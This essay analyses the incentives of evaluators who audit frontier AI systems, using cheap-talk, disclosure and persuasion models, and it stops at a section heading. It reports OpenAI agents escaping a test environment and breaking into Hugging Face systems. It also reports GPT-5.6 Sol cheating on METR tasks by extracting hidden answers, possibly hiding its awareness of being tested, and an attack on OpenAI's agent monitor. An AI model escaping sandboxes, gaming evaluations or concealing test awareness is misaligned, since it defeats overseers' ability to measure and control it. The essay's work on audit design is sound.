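# Evaluator incentives and the informativeness of frontier AI audits

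## What makes an audit of a frontier AI system informative?

An audit of a frontier AI system investigates one of the most capable AI systems in existence and the company that built it, and includes a final written report. It involves three parties. The developer is the company whose system is audited, for example OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The evaluator is a person or body outside the developer's product teams who assesses the system and reports on it. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research do this work, as do the consultancy Accenture and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. The regulator is whoever makes a decision based on the report, usually a public authority that can decide whether a developer may release a system. In the United States, that role is still largely unfilled. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that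 executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary promise at the White House in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Most audits start with tests of the model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI described automated question sets; tasks in which the model acts on its own, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system; sessions in which domain experts probe the model's abilities; and studies that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. The institute's staff also attack the safeguards, meaning the filters and refusal training that keep users away from a model's dangerous abilities. A frontier audit can also cover information security, such as whether a thief could copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and internal decisions,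 such as who approved a release and whether staff followed the company's own rules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for this breadth because an evaluator can assess one part of a company correctly and still be wrong about the company as a whole. For example, the public product may be well controlled while an internal research model with wider permissions is not, and filters offer no protection once someone runs stolen weights without them.

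Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that conduct evaluations, define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Their definition requires deep, secure access to non-public information. They sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1, limited assurance, typically takes a few weeks, covers one system and relies heavily on the developer's own statements. Level 2, moderate assurance, takes months and adds partial access to model internals, internal documents and staff interviews. Level 3, high assurance, runs for years, with full access to all models and authority to look anywhere. Level 4, very high assurance, requires continuous verification that can catch a developer who is actively trying to deceive. In January 2026 they thought only Level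 1 was immediately achievable, and proposed it as the minimum for frontier AI in general.

The levels describe how much an evaluator could learn, while informativeness is how far a report moves a rational reader's beliefs towards the truth and so improves the reader's decision. A report can improve beliefs without improving the decision, because a regulator may learn something from it and still do what it would have done anyway. The default decision is what the regulator does if the evaluator reports nothing new. An audit that could never change that decision has no practical value, however accurate the report.

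### Effort and candour

Effort is how hard the evaluator searches for evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the researchers at first had only two days on site. It also reports their acknowledgement that the volume of material had forced them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than a human researcher's. Nothing here suggests the researchers were lazy, but six days limited how much they could search,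 and a reader has to weigh the findings accordingly.

Candour is how fully the evaluator reports what it found. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it stated at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers still can't tell what it would have written without the approval step. In October METR obtained freer terms from Anthropic. As Infobae reported in *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's approval to publish. An evaluator's freedom to report its findings can therefore depend on both the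 developer and the evaluator's tier.

Goodwill alone does not prevent arguments over redactions. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that these arguments arise because what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk. An evaluator can at least tell readers how much the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, states at the start of its summary that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

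### Hard and soft evidence

Hard evidence is a finding that others can check, which an evaluator can withhold but cannot invent. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes an example from October 2026. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's engineers can test whether each attack works.

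Soft evidence is a judgement that others cannot check and that the evaluator can misstate without penalty. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, gives what is effectively a pure example, a report to the effect that "based on private facts, things look ok". His own test, however, is whether a conclusion relies on facts missing from the report, so a plainly stated fact passes even if readers must take it on trust. Informativeness depends on whether the particular reader can check the claim. An attack on OpenAI's monitoring is hard evidence for OpenAI and for a regulator that can demand a demonstration, but fairly soft evidence for a newspaper reader.

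Real reports mix the two. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR drew on unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark the conclusions that rested on these sources. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first Level 1 audits. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. That is a judgement, but the review gave reasons that a reader can weigh, including the sample size and framing of a survey on which Anthropic had relied.

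A contract can also turn soft evidence into harder evidence. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms on which Apollo Research works inside OpenAI. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule makes Apollo's reporting less candid, but it means that OpenAI or Apollo must vouch for any information from these conversations that is published.

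The distinction matters most when an audit finds no problems. Others can rerun a successful attack, but they will find it much harder to confirm that an auditor who found nothing searched properly.

### A running example

A clean report is one in which the evaluator names no serious danger. Brundage and colleagues give an example for their lowest level, from an imagined three-week evaluation: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An evaluator who had run no tests could truthfully write the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among common flaws in safety reasoning. That warning is sound, but finding nothing is some evidence of absence when the evaluator has really looked, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence,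 can be used to calculate how much.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a published study. A model has a probability q = 0.2 of being dangerous before the audit. A real search finds hard evidence in a dangerous model with probability d = 0.8 and never raises a false alarm about a safe one. The evaluator does a real search with probability s and otherwise only appears to search. It reports whatever it finds.

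A safe model then always receives a clean report. A dangerous model receives one unless the evaluator searches and the search succeeds, so its chance of a clean report is 1 − sd. Adding the two cases, the overall chance of a clean report is (1 − q) + q(1 − sd), which simplifies to 1 − qsd. The chance that a model is dangerous, given a clean report, is therefore

q(1 − sd) / (1 − qsd).

It may be easier to picture 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous.

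| Chance of a real search (s) | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models with a clean report | All clean reports | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 40 | 840 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 | 920 | 13.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

The evaluator could use the same wording in all three rows. In the first row, a clean report lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance of danger to about a quarter of what it was. In the last row, it doesn't change the estimate.

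If the evaluator publishes a finding only with probability c, sc replaces s in the formula, so candour affects the result in the same way as effort. An evaluator that always searches but withholds half of what it finds leaves a 13.0% chance of danger after a clean report. An honest evaluator that searches half the time leaves the same chance, so readers cannot tell the two apart from their clean reports.

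Even with full effort, the figure is 4.8%, because the search misses one dangerous model in five. A better search, with d = 0.95, would lower it to 1.2%. How good a search can be depends partly on what the developer provides. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training small neural networks to carry out three tasks, varying the access to the target model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. Queries and network size mattered more than access for measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The first layer of internal access was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, while more data and computing power helped modestly. An evaluator's d therefore changes with the danger in question and the terms of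 access.

The regulator does not observe s and has to guess it. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models this with an auditor who chooses how hard to work and a reader of the audit report who guesses that effort and updates by Bayes' rule. In the model, the auditor works harder when the reader has some private information, because a lax auditor is then more likely to be punished. By that reasoning, a regulator with even modest expertise of its own would learn more from other people's audits.

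Suppose, again as an illustration, that a regulator thinks releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one. It should permit release only when the chance of danger is below 10%, so at 20% it holds the model back by default. If s = 1, a clean report lowers the chance to 4.8% and the regulator permits release. If s = 0.5, a clean report lowers the chance only to 13.0%. The regulator has learned something but still refuses release, so the audit was useless to it. A clean report changes the decision only when s exceeds roughly 0.69.

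A regulator who puts the ratio at three to one has a threshold of 25% and permits release by default. A clean report never changes this regulator's decision, so the audit is useful only when it finds a danger. Half the searching therefore gives this regulator half the benefit, whereas it gave the stricter regulator none.

### What the evaluator wants

A real search to find out whether a danger is present takes time, skill, access and computing power. An evaluator needs some reason to do that work and to publish unwelcome findings.

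Payment is the most familiar evaluator incentive and draws the most suspicion. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. METR, by contrast, states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Reputation may discipline both kinds of evaluator. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its assessments.

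An evaluator can also have a stake, meaning that it stands to gain or lose from the regulator's decision itself, apart from any fee for the work. A stake can come from a rivalry motive, which is a wish for the developer or another evaluator to do worse. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems. A stake can also come from a mission motive, which is a wish to bring about some outcome, such as fewer catastrophes, whoever profits.

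The evaluator with the fewest ties to the developer may not be the most informative. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) models auditors who decide whether to accept a manager's report, and finds that a more independent auditor may communicate more vaguely when the manager has a strong incentive to inflate the report. Knowing that an evaluator is independent of the developer is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what the evaluator wants.

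## When can a regulator believe an evaluator who has a stake in the decision?

Suppose a regulator knows what the evaluator wants, and the evaluator has finished its work and knows how dangerous the model is. The regulator is then unsure only whether the evaluator will report its findings honestly. Economists study this situation as a game between a sender (here the evaluator), who has information, and a receiver (the regulator), who makes a decision that affects them both. How much the regulator can learn depends first on whether the evidence is soft or hard.

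### Soft evidence

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased adviser can convey through soft evidence. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because sending a false message takes no more effort and carries no greater direct penalty than sending a true one.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare goes through the simplest version. The truth is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In a frontier audit, t could be the strictness of safeguards that a fully informed regulator would choose, from 0 (release freely) to 1 (do not release). The evaluator knows t and the regulator doesn't. The regulator chooses a strictness y and suffers a loss of (y − t)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The evaluator's loss is (y − t − b)², where b is its bias, which both sides know. Whatever the value of t, the evaluator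 wants safeguards stricter by b than a fully informed regulator would choose.

Full candour is unstable. If the regulator took every number at face value, an evaluator with b = 0.05 who knew that t was 0.50 would report 0.55 and get the decision it wanted. The regulator could subtract 0.05 from every report, but then the evaluator would add 0.10, and the regulator would have to subtract more.

A vaguer report can survive. Suppose the evaluator says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at t₁. A regulator who hears "low" knows that t lies somewhere between 0 and t₁, and chooses the midpoint, t₁/2. After "high" it chooses (t₁ + 1)/2. The evaluator will use the two words honestly only if it is indifferent between them when the truth lies exactly on the line. Its favourite decision at that point is t₁ + b, and since the losses are symmetric, this must fall halfway between the regulator's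 two decisions:

t₁ + b = ½ [t₁/2 + (t₁ + 1)/2], which gives t₁ = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.05, the line is at 0.40, and the regulator sets strictness at 0.20 after hearing "low" and 0.70 after hearing "high". An evaluator who knows that t is 0.39 wants a strictness of 0.44. It finds 0.20 too lax, but exaggerating by saying "high" would move the regulator to 0.70, which is even further from 0.44, so it truthfully says "low".

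With more than two categories, the same condition has to hold at every line. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, reduces it to a rule for successive lines, θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b, which means each category must be wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.05, three categories have widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. These add up to 1 if w = 0.133, which puts the lines at 0.133 and 0.467. Four categories would need 4w + 1.2 = 1, which would make w negative, so three is the maximum.

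The table illustrates the rule with several biases. The last column compares the regulator's expected loss with what it would be if the evaluator said nothing.

| Bias (b) | Most categories possible | Dividing lines | Share of the regulator's loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 100% |

At b = 0.25, the formula puts the only dividing line at zero, so the "low" category disappears. The regulator then learns nothing from the report, even though the evaluator is fully informed.

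Because the categories have unequal widths, an evaluator who wants strict safeguards is most precise when it reports that danger is low, which is the report that goes against its wishes. The pattern is reversed for a developer-friendly evaluator. With a bias of the same size, 0.05, the lines between its categories are at 0.533 and 0.867. Its warnings are therefore fairly precise, but its clean report is vague because it covers everything from 0 to 0.533.

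The vagueness hurts the evaluator as well as the regulator. In the quadratic case, as Wolitzky notes, the evaluator's expected loss is the regulator's plus b², where b is the evaluator's bias. The regulator allows for that bias, so the evaluator can't shift the average decision. An evaluator with a stake therefore has its own reason to look for ways to be believed.

These figures are also a best case, because there is always another equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to abandon alone) in which the regulator ignores every report and the evaluator has no reason to write a careful one. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for focusing on the equilibrium with the most categories. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof of their main theorem, which still holds.

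Many regulatory decisions are also yes-or-no, which changes which stakes make an evaluator hard to believe. Sobel (2007), in his lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, gives two conditions for soft evidence to be informative. What the sender wants must vary with what it knows, and the sender and receiver must have some interest in common. An evaluator that wants the model released whatever it finds fails the first condition, because it would offer the same reassurance every time. If an evaluator wants dangerous models stopped and safe ones released, and knows which kind it is evaluating, the regulator can believe it even if evaluator and regulator weigh the possible errors very differently. For a yes-or-no decision, a regulator should therefore ask whether any finding would make the evaluator want a refusal.

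A regulator may be able to believe an evaluator's comparisons even if the evaluator always wants a release. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who gains equally from selling either. The seller can credibly tell the buyer which is better, and in Wolitzky's example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, if an evaluator wants a developer to release something, a regulator could believe it about which of two versions is safer. Wolitzky questions how robust this is, since a slight private preference for one of the goods might determine what the seller says.

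A long relationship between a regulator and an evaluator helps less than one might expect, even leaving aside the evaluator's reputation with others. The regulator could threaten to ignore the evaluator permanently after a single lie. But Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, point out that carrying out this threat would hurt both parties, so they would rather agree to start again. They prove that when the parties can renegotiate in this way, the decision maker can't get close to its ideal outcome. It can still get the expert to tell the truth, but only by partly accommodating what the expert wants, and in the Crawford and Sobel setting a more biased expert leaves the decision maker worse off. Their model also assumes that the truth comes out after every round. With a rare catastrophe, that might take years, so a real regulator would probably do worse.

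### When lying has a cost

Few evaluators can misstate a judgement without any consequence to themselves. A false statement may trouble their conscience, expose them to a lawsuit or break their organisation's rules. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats lying as costly, an intermediate case between cheap talk and hard evidence.

*Private Languages* (Bertomeu 2026) extends this to a sender who is penalized for departing from a private reference point, such as an auditor's internal risk score. Without a penalty, reports can convey only coarse categories, but with any penalty, however small, there is an equilibrium in which the reader can recover almost the whole truth. In that equilibrium, the sender exaggerates enormously, by an amount that depends on the truth. This spreads the reports so far apart that variation in the private score barely obscures the truth, and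 a reader who knows the pattern can work backwards to it. A public authority seems unlikely to read audit reports this way.

The same work also finds, more usefully, that when the two sides' interests diverge moderately, a report that combines a verbal category with a number tied to the internal score does better than one that uses either alone. When their interests nearly coincide, words alone do better than the combination, because the words are already precise and the number adds noise from the private score.

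### Hard evidence

If a regulator can verify an evaluator's evidence, the evaluator cannot lie about it and can only withhold it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that withholding can be self-defeating. Suppose a developer-friendly evaluator has a safety score for a model, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. The score might be the share of a fixed set of attacks that the safeguards blocked, which others could check by rerunning the attacks. The evaluator wants the regulator to think the model is as safe as possible. It can publish the score or withhold it, and the regulator knows that the score exists.

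If the regulator learned nothing from silence, it would assume an average score of 0.5. Every evaluator with a score above 0.5 would then publish. Silence would now mean a score below 0.5, so the regulator would assume 0.25, and everyone above 0.25 would publish. The regulator would then assume 0.125, and the process would continue until only an evaluator with a score of zero had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it works, the regulator gets full information from an evaluator that would have preferred to hide most of it.

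It stops working when the evaluator may have nothing to publish. Ronald Dye made this point in 1985. If some evaluators are silent because their tests failed or never ran, one with a bad score can hide among them. Let p be the chance that the evaluator has a score, and c the threshold below which it hides one. Silence then comes either from an uninformed evaluator, for whom the average score is 0.5, or from an informed one that is hiding a score between 0 and c, for whom the average is c/2. At the threshold the evaluator is indifferent, so c must equal the regulator's estimate after silence:

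c = [(1 − p)/2 + pc²/2] / [(1 − p) + pc].

This simplifies to c = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). The numbers below are again an illustration.

| Chance that the evaluator has a score (p) | Hides scores below | Chance of silence | Share of silences that hide a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 10% | 90% |

When an evaluator is more likely to have results (a higher p), it withholds them less often, and its silence is more suspicious. A regulator therefore gains by finding out which tests the evaluator completed, even before seeing any results. Each test that the evaluator can't plausibly claim to have skipped moves p closer to 1 and makes results harder to withhold.

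It also matters whether the evidence proves that a danger is at least a certain size or at most that size. In Sobel's slides, the sender wants a high decision. If it can prove that the truth is at least as high as it really is, the receiver learns the truth, but if it can prove only that the truth is no higher, no new equilibria appear. Much of the hard evidence in a frontier audit, such as a working attack, proves that a danger is at least a certain size. That suits an evaluator who wants strict safeguards. It will publish whatever attacks it has, so its silence is reassuring if the regulator knows it searched well. A developer-friendly evaluator would need to prove that the danger is no larger than it claims, and a failed search can't prove that. The safety score in the example is therefore a favourable case. Where such scores don't exist, most of the reassurance a developer-friendly evaluator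 can offer is soft.

### When the reader does not know the stake

Unravelling also requires the regulator to know which results the evaluator would like to hide. Suppose everyone knows the evaluator has a score, but the evaluator is equally likely to favour the developer or to want the developer to fail. The friendly type publishes scores above 0.5 and hides the rest, and the hostile type does the reverse. A silent evaluator is then as likely to be hiding a good score as a bad one, so the regulator's estimate after silence stays at 0.5 and neither type has a reason to change what it publishes. Half of all scores stay hidden, whereas all of them would be published if the regulator knew which type it faced.

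Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, models this problem as a seller who can disclose evidence about an object's value to a buyer who doesn't know how much the seller would earn from the sale. Her main application is financial advisers who receive undisclosed commissions. She finds that when the seller can't commit to a disclosure rule beforehand, making its motives public always leads it to reveal more of what it knows. This supports the usual advice that evaluators should declare their interests.

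The advice can fail when the seller does commit beforehand. A seller with hidden motives uses disclosure to steer buyers from less profitable objects towards more profitable ones, and it has to release some real information to do so. Once buyers can see what each sale is worth to the seller, steering stops working and the seller loses that reason to inform them. This transparency makes the seller less informative if each further improvement in a buyer's opinion adds less to the chance of a sale than the one before, and more informative if each adds more. In Onuchic's model, transparency can also weaken the incentive to gather evidence.

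An evaluator can steer a regulator toward a favored model or developer only when it evaluates several. One that audits a single model from a single developer has little scope to do so, so the case for having it declare its stakes looks fairly safe. That case is less safe for a firm that evaluates many developers and earns more from some than from others.

### Committing to the tests in advance

An evaluator with a stake in a regulator's decision can influence it through the choice of tests, even if the regulator tries to ensure candour by having the evaluator fix its tests and reporting rule before it sees any results. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor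 chooses the investigation but must by law report its full outcome.

Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. A prosecutor whose investigations left no doubt would get 30 convictions. He gets more with an investigation that indicates guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how he designed it. Half of the 60 defendants it implicates are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict them all. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

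The same thing can happen with the 1,000 models from the running example, where a full search finds 160 of the 200 dangerous ones. The stricter regulator weights harms nine to one and accepts at most a 10% chance of danger. A developer-friendly evaluator that chooses its own tests, and commits to reporting their results honestly, would pick tests that find only about 111 dangerous models. About 89 dangerous models would then remain among the roughly 889 with clean reports, so a model with a clean report would have a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is right at the regulator's limit.

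| What the regulator relies on | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back | Total harm, in units of one safe model held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Tests that the evaluator prefers | 89 | 0 | 800 |
| Full search | 40 | 0 | 360 |

The evaluator was candid, but the audit gave the regulator no useful information. The evaluator's commitment to disclose its results kept it from withholding any, but its stake in the decision still influenced which tests it chose.

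A regulator can respond by choosing the tests itself or by setting a stricter standard than it would otherwise want. If it committed to permitting release only when the chance of danger is below 5%, the evaluator would need tests that find 158 of the 200 dangerous models. That would cut the total harm to about 380, close to what a full search achieves. But the regulator would have to stick to its standard and refuse a model with a 7% chance of danger, even though, on the evidence, it ought to permit release.

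Evaluators may also often be unable to bind themselves. Wolitzky remarks that the commitment assumption is often inappropriate. An evaluator can publish its protocol in advance, but a frontier model may then do something the protocol does not cover.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

This happened to METR in June 2026, when it was trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

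METR's standard rule is to mark such attempts as failures. It published what happens under that rule and under two others.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The evidence consists of recorded attempts at automated tasks and is as hard as any in this field. Even so, the result varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the evaluator treats attempts in which the model stole the answer. Each treatment is defensible, because stealing the answer doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. An evaluator could have published only the 11.3-hour result to reassure the public, or only the 270-hour result to alarm it, without stating anything false.

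Publishing all three removes most of that freedom, because a reader who disagrees with the standard rule can use another row. It also helps that METR already had a standard rule, so it did not choose the rule after seeing which answer it gave. METR said it considered none of the figures a robust measurement. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, one reason the higher values are unstable is that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are designed to take 16 hours or more.

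The three rows don't show all the judgement involved. Someone had to decide which attempts were cheating, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats. More importantly, METR based its conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, not on the time horizon. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. For an outside reader, the evidence behind that conclusion is much weaker than the table.

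By publishing its observations, the same report allowed others to dispute its reading of the model's behaviour. METR regarded the open cheating, and OpenAI's willingness to share incidents, as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. Transformer, in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, contrasted this with Apollo Research's finding that the model mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor did. The model may notice tests less often, or it may have learned not to mention them. METR had raised a similar worry that future models might show fewer bad tendencies because they had become better at hiding them.

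OpenAI had the right to review the post. According to METR's footnote, the informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. As in Dye's model, a reader of a different report under the same contract couldn't tell whether a missing conclusion had never existed or had been blocked.

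### Readers who do not see through the report

These theoretical results all assume a fully rational reader, who draws every correct inference from what they know about the evaluator's incentives, even if they don't know them exactly. Laboratory experiments partly support this. de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders use free messages or give up money to make a message more credible. Senders preferred free messages, but as the two sides' interests moved apart, communication through these messages tended to break down and some senders began to pay, roughly as the theory predicts. However, Kartik's model, in which lying itself lowers the sender's payoff, fitted the behaviour best. In another experiment, Chung and Harbaugh found that most subjects were somewhat averse to lying and that decision makers partly discounted biased recommendations. Making the expert's incentives transparent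 could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice.

So people in experiments are somewhat more honest than cheap-talk theory assumes. We don't know how far either result carries over to a professional evaluator facing a regulator, with far more money at stake.

Silence misleads a credulous regulator most when the evaluator is well informed. In the earlier example, a developer-friendly evaluator may have a safety score. If the regulator always takes silence to mean that the evaluator found nothing, it assumes a score of 0.5, and the evaluator hides any score below that. If the evaluator has a score half the time, the true average after silence is 0.42, so the regulator overestimates safety by 0.08 on average. If the evaluator has a score 90% of the time, the true average is 0.30 and the overestimate grows to 0.20.

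Credulous readers also reduce what sceptical readers learn. Suppose that half the audience is credulous, and that the evaluator cares about the average opinion of the whole audience. If the evaluator has a 90% chance of having a score, it hides any score below 0.38. It would hide only scores below 0.24 if the whole audience were sceptical. The sceptics still interpret silence correctly, but they no longer see scores between 0.24 and 0.38.

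## What does a clean report mean when nobody knows what it cost to look?

An evaluator that would report everything it found may still find little, because searching takes effort and the evaluator may not want the answer enough to make that effort. When evaluators choose how hard to search, the one whose reports are easiest to believe may not be the best one to appoint.

### Disagreement as a reason to search

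*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) studies a decision maker choosing an adviser. The candidates are equally able and want exactly what the decision maker wants. They differ only in what they believe before anyone investigates.

In an audit, the decision could again be how strict a model's safeguards should be, with the regulator and the evaluator each losing the square of any error. The scale runs in both directions from 0, the strictness that the regulator initially thinks is right. A more worried evaluator thinks the right strictness is µ > 0. Each knows the other's opinion but keeps its own.

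The evaluator chooses the probability that its investigation succeeds, and a higher probability costs more. If the investigation succeeds, it produces one piece of hard evidence, a noisy measurement s of the true danger. Otherwise it produces nothing, and as in Dye's model, the regulator cannot tell whether the investigation failed or the evaluator is withholding evidence.

Anyone who sees the evidence gives it a weight of ρ, between 0 and 1, and gives their own prior opinion a weight of 1 − ρ. The regulator's new estimate is ρs and the evaluator's is ρs + (1 − ρ)µ. Evidence therefore shrinks the disagreement from µ to (1 − ρ)µ but doesn't remove it.

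Suppose that µ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and the variance of each side's initial belief is 1. If the investigation's results are public, the worried evaluator gains from evidence in two ways. Evidence reduces uncertainty, which is worth ρ times the variance, or 0.8, to any evaluator. The worried evaluator also thinks the regulator is wrong by 1 and expects evidence to reduce that error to 0.2, which is worth 1² − 0.2² = 0.96. Che and Kartik call this second gain the persuasion motive. Evidence is worth 1.76 to the worried evaluator and only 0.8 to a like-minded one, so the worried evaluator searches harder. Each side expects the evidence to move the other toward its own view.

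If the results are private, candour suffers. Mildly reassuring evidence would lead the regulator to relax the safeguards further than the worried evaluator thinks wise, so the evaluator keeps it back. The regulator expects this and treats silence as a sign of suppressed good news. Suppose the investigation succeeds 90% of the time. In equilibrium, the evaluator then withholds any s between about −0.83 and −0.33, and the regulator responds to silence by setting strictness at −0.27. A worried evaluator who comes back with nothing leaves the regulator less worried than before. (It does publish very reassuring evidence, below −0.83, because silence would then leave the safeguards stricter than even the evaluator thinks right.)

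This suspicion gives the evaluator another reason to search, since only evidence can dispel it. Che and Kartik call this reason the motive to avoid prejudice, and in this example it adds at least 0.61 to the value of finding something. They illustrate the suspicion with Kenneth Starr, the special counsel who investigated President Clinton and whom the public generally saw as right-leaning. They ask what people would have concluded if Starr had found nothing, and what they would have concluded if a left-leaning counsel had been just as silent.

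The regulator therefore faces a trade-off. An evaluator who disagrees with it looks harder but hides some of what it finds. In the example, the regulator expects about 15% of possible findings to be hidden. A like-minded evaluator would be best if effort were fixed, but Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement always beats none when the evaluator chooses its effort. This is because the motive to persuade grows with the square of the disagreement, while the loss from withheld evidence grows roughly with its cube. A smaller disagreement shrinks both the range of evidence the evaluator hides and the error each omission causes. If the disagreement is a tenth as large, the motive is a hundredth as strong, but the loss is only about a thousandth as large.

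The same reasoning counts against letting the evaluator decide whether to release a model. An evaluator with that power doesn't need to persuade anyone or dispel their suspicion, so it searches only to reduce its own uncertainty.

### Beliefs and stakes

A stake affects an evaluator's incentives differently from a belief. An evaluator that shares the regulator's beliefs but wants stricter safeguards whatever the truth does not expect evidence to move the regulator in its direction, because on average it expects the evidence to confirm what both already believe. It therefore has no persuasion motive. It still has a motive to avoid prejudice, but Che and Kartik find that for small stakes the loss of candour cancels the benefit of that motive. In their numerical example, a small stake leaves the decision maker worse off than no stake, and only a very large one leaves it better off.

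An evaluator who wants strict safeguards and expects the evidence to support them (Che and Kartik's "zealot") has more reason to search than one who wants them but doubts that the evidence will help (their "sceptic"). A regulator with many candidates could do better than either by appointing someone whose belief and stake have opposite effects on how strict they want safeguards to be. In the example above, that evaluator would expect the model to be dangerous (µ = 1) but would accept safeguards looser by 0.2 than the regulator would if they shared the same beliefs. The evaluator's stake exactly cancels the disagreement that remains after they see the evidence, so the evaluator publishes everything and still has a motive to persuade. Such evaluators may be hard to find, and the regulator would need to measure both belief and stake to identify one.

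These results depend on a decision that can take any value. When the choice is between release and refusal, a stake in the outcome can give an evaluator good reason to search. Che and Kartik discuss a jury model by Gerardi and Yariv in which a biased juror dislikes the default decision. New evidence can overturn that default but cannot lead to a decision the juror likes less. Having only two options also makes extreme evaluators less useful, since evidence is unlikely to change which one they prefer. *When is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, a 2022 Cambridge working paper, revisits when a decision maker should choose an adviser who leans the other way.

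In Che and Kartik's model, if advisers differ only in how much they trust their own evidence, the decision maker does best with one who thinks its evidence is perfect, because that adviser values evidence most and has no reason to hide it. This result deserves caution because the model leaves out other likely effects of overconfidence, such as a habit of stopping once the first test gives an answer.

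### Gathering evidence openly or in secret

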